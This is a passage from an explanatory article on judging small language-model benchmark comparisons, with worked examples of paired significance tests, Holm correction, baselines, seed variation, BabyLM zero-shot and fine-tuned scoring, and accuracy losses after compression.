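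Both are labelled base models, but after its main pretraining on 6 trillion tokens, MobileMoE-S trained on another 500 billion from a mixture with more mathematics, code and science. This raised its MMLU score from 33.5% to 43.7% and its average from 44.8% to 46.5%. Without this stage, it would have trailed Qwen. IBM describes a similar stage for Granite 4.1, in which about 12% of the text was instruction data and another 12.5% was long worked reasoning.

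Chen and colleagues compare training tokens only with models whose developers reported them, which excludes Qwen3.5. The table therefore can't show whether MobileMoE-S learned more per token than Qwen3.5.

Missing tests are harder to notice than missing settings. Chen and colleagues tested only the instruction-trained versions of the models on programming and instruction following. IBM's model card leaves out BoolQ, PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC, and gives no scores for competing models. Dropping tests that no longer distinguish good models is reasonable, but anyone who wants to compare Granite's 3-billion-parameter model with Qwen3.5 2B on HellaSwag has to run the test on both.

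### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

A test is a sample of the questions its creators could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary for this reason. For two accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n items, treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n ]

If model A scores 40% on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 items and model B scores 43%, the standard error of the 3-point gap is 2.0 points. The gap is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, which is below the 1.96 conventionally required for statistical significance. Its 95% interval runs from about −1 to +7 points.

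Treating the scores as independent ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Some questions are easy for both and some are hard for both, and neither kind helps to tell the models apart. A paired test uses only the items where exactly one model is right:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 379 | 90 |
| A wrong | 125 | 578 |

With b for the 125 items that only B got right and c for the 90 that only A got right, the paired standard error is

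√[ b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n ] ÷ n = √[ 215 − 35² ÷ 1,172 ] ÷ 1,172 ≈ 0.0125

The standard error is now 1.25 points, so the same 3-point gap is 2.4 standard errors. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 5.4 points, which excludes zero, so the gap is significant. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2% of samples.

On ARC-Challenge, MobileMoE-S leads Qwen3.5 0.8B by 2.5 points, or 29 items. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap has a standard error of 2.1 points and isn't significant. Under the paired test, it would be significant if there were fewer than about 219 items that only one of the models got right. Readers can't run that test because the published accuracies don't include this count.

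This is the main reason to publish each model's answer to every item. Readers could also use the answers to compute balanced accuracy on BoolQ, or to drop faulty items and score the rest. CodeSOTA publishes all 2,000 sentence completions from a grammar test it ran on 20 models, along with the explanations of the language model that graded them. Because the answers were saved, a second model could check 100 of the grades. It disagreed with six and was unsure about two.

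Testing many gaps also raises the chance of a false positive. If two models were equally good on 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one gap significant at the 5% level would be about 51%. The Holm correction requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. *More Than Just Style* (2026) applies it to paired comparisons of prompts on BoolQ and ARC-Easy. One drop of 1.6 points on 2,000 ARC-Easy items had a p-value of 0.009 before correction and 0.14 after correction for 36 tests.

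These standard errors cover only the choice of test items, not the choice of prompt. They can show that one released model is better than another on questions of this kind, but not that its training recipe is better, because a second training run with the same recipe would score differently.

### What does the average hide?

MobileMoE-S and Qwen3.5 0.8B each win seven of the 14 tests, and their averages are nearly equal because large gaps in both directions cancel out. MobileMoE-S would lead by 1.3 points without BoolQ, and Qwen would lead by 0.9 without TriviaQA. One model is the better choice for recalling facts and the other for arithmetic, so the averages don't help someone choose a model for either task.

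Qwen's 14.4-point lead on BoolQ is more than 12 standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. But MobileMoE-S's 60.2% is below the 62.2% that always answering "yes" would score, which suggests a problem with the bare prompt. After instruction training, MobileMoE-S rises to 72.3% and Qwen drops to 62.5%, so the base scores didn't predict which finished model would answer such questions better.

The BoolQ scores in the HobbyLM table are similarly misleading. The 130-million-parameter model scores 61.3% and the 500-million-parameter model scores 51.0%, although the larger model was trained on four times as much text and predicts text better. Both scores are below the majority baseline, so the smaller model's 10-point lead isn't evidence of better reading comprehension. The lead still raises the smaller model's seven-test average by about 1.5 points relative to the larger model's.

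### How to redo the comparison

If the published table doesn't show clearly which model is better, a reader can usually rerun both, since they are small. The order of the steps matters because choices made after seeing the scores can favor one model.

1. Decide what the comparison is for. Choose the tests, metrics and prompts before running anything.
2. Reproduce a known result. Before testing their own models, Santhanalakshmi Ganesan and colleagues checked their setup on two others, and got averages of 42.2% and 52.8% where the published figures were 42.4% and 53.0%.
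3. Run both models in the same version of the same software. CodeSOTA's rules for its own re-runs also require fixed versions of the datasets and weights, full test sets, matching numerical precision and saved outputs.
4. Put the chance and majority baselines in the table.
5. Test both models in the cloze and multiple-choice formulations, with the same few prompts, and show each result as well as the best one.
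6. Calculate paired gaps with intervals, and correct for the number of tests.
7. If the goal is to adapt the model, fine-tune both on the same data. Try the same learning rates for each and choose between them on validation questions.
8. Repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, which change the order of the training data and the starting values of any added weights.
9. Report the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores side by side.

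Five seeds are often enough to show whether a small lead is stable. Suppose two fine-tuned models average 80% and 81% over five seeds each, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of one point. The standard error of the gap is √(1 ÷ 5 + 1 ÷ 5), or about 0.6 points, so the one-point lead could easily be luck. With one run each, the tester wouldn't know how much the scores vary between seeds.

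### Reporting both scores in BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, uses both fine-tuned and zero-shot scores. Its evaluation fine-tunes each model on up to 10,000 training examples per task from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. Its zero-shot tests include BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, and EWoK, which also compares probabilities but tests basic knowledge of the world.

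Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025), in *CLASS-IT*, used these tests to find out whether very small models benefit from instruction training. They trained models with 100 and 140 million parameters on about 91 million words, then gave copies of them conversations, questions and answers, or both. To combine tests with different scales, they converted each score to a z-score:

z = (model's score − average score of all models on the task) ÷ standard deviation of those scores

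In the fine-tuned tests, the larger models did better, and on every task at least one instruction-trained version beat the version without such training. Only the two versions trained on conversations and questions one after the other were above average on every task. In the zero-shot tests, instruction training had no consistent effect, and the two sizes had similar accuracy. The smaller models were clearly better only at predicting human reading times and brain responses.

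Capone and colleagues could have concluded from the fine-tuned scores alone that instruction training helps and that the larger size is better, but the zero-shot scores alone would have given them little support for either conclusion. Their explanation is that instruction training prepares a model for learning tasks but disturbs some of its general knowledge of language. That is plausible, but the gains were small and varied from task to task. Z-scores can also exaggerate the gains, because a tiny lead produces a large z when all models are within half a point of one another.

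### Which score suits which decision?

| Decision | Most useful score | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model unchanged | Score of the exact version, in the format users will need | Written answers, speed and memory |
| Choose a model to fine-tune | Score after equal fine-tuning on similar data | Several seeds and general tests afterwards |
| Choose pretraining data | Probability of right answers and cloze accuracy at several checkpoints | Tests unlike the chosen data |
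| Check a compressed model | Paired change from the original on each test | Tests with written answers |

The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* shows that general scores can be poor predictors of fine-tuning results. Its developers gave ten models the same LoRA training on 3,229 Chinese cosmetics reviews to extract each opinion and its subject. SmolLM2-360M had the highest HellaSwag and ARC-Easy scores of the seven base models in the report, but came last of the ten on this task. It had scored at chance on two Chinese knowledge tests, so zero-shot testing in Chinese would have revealed the weakness before fine-tuning.

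Even an average score on relevant tests can mislead. The instruction-trained MiniCPM4-0.5B led Hunyuan-0.5B by almost 16 points on average across 11 Chinese and English tests, but trailed it by two points after fine-tuning on the reviews. MNN-Pocket came first with an F1 of 80.2%, against 78.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. Its developers used one learning rate for all models and reported one result for each, so a buyer should repeat the test before relying on the 1.6-point lead.

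A gain on one kind of test isn't enough to justify a choice of pretraining data. L20-Edu-135M leads OPT-125M, an older model, by 9.7 points on ARC-Easy but trails it by 12.5 on LAMBADA, and their averages over six tests differ by half a point. *Arkios* attributes part of its own ARC lead to training text that resembles school science. A developer should test that explanation before adopting the same data.

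Compression reduces the precision of a model's weights so that the model takes up less memory. The natural comparison is with the original model. Both versions answer the same way on most items, so a paired test can detect small losses. Chen and colleagues compressed their instruction-trained models to four bits per weight, with further training to limit the loss of accuracy. MobileMoE-S's average over the 14 tests fell from 46.7% to 44.0%. Its ARC-Challenge score hardly changed, but its GSM8K score fell from 52.2% to 40.8%. The medium-sized model's average also fell by less than three points, but its Natural Questions score fell from 17.5% to 5.0%. A developer who checked only ARC-Challenge or the average would have missed both losses.
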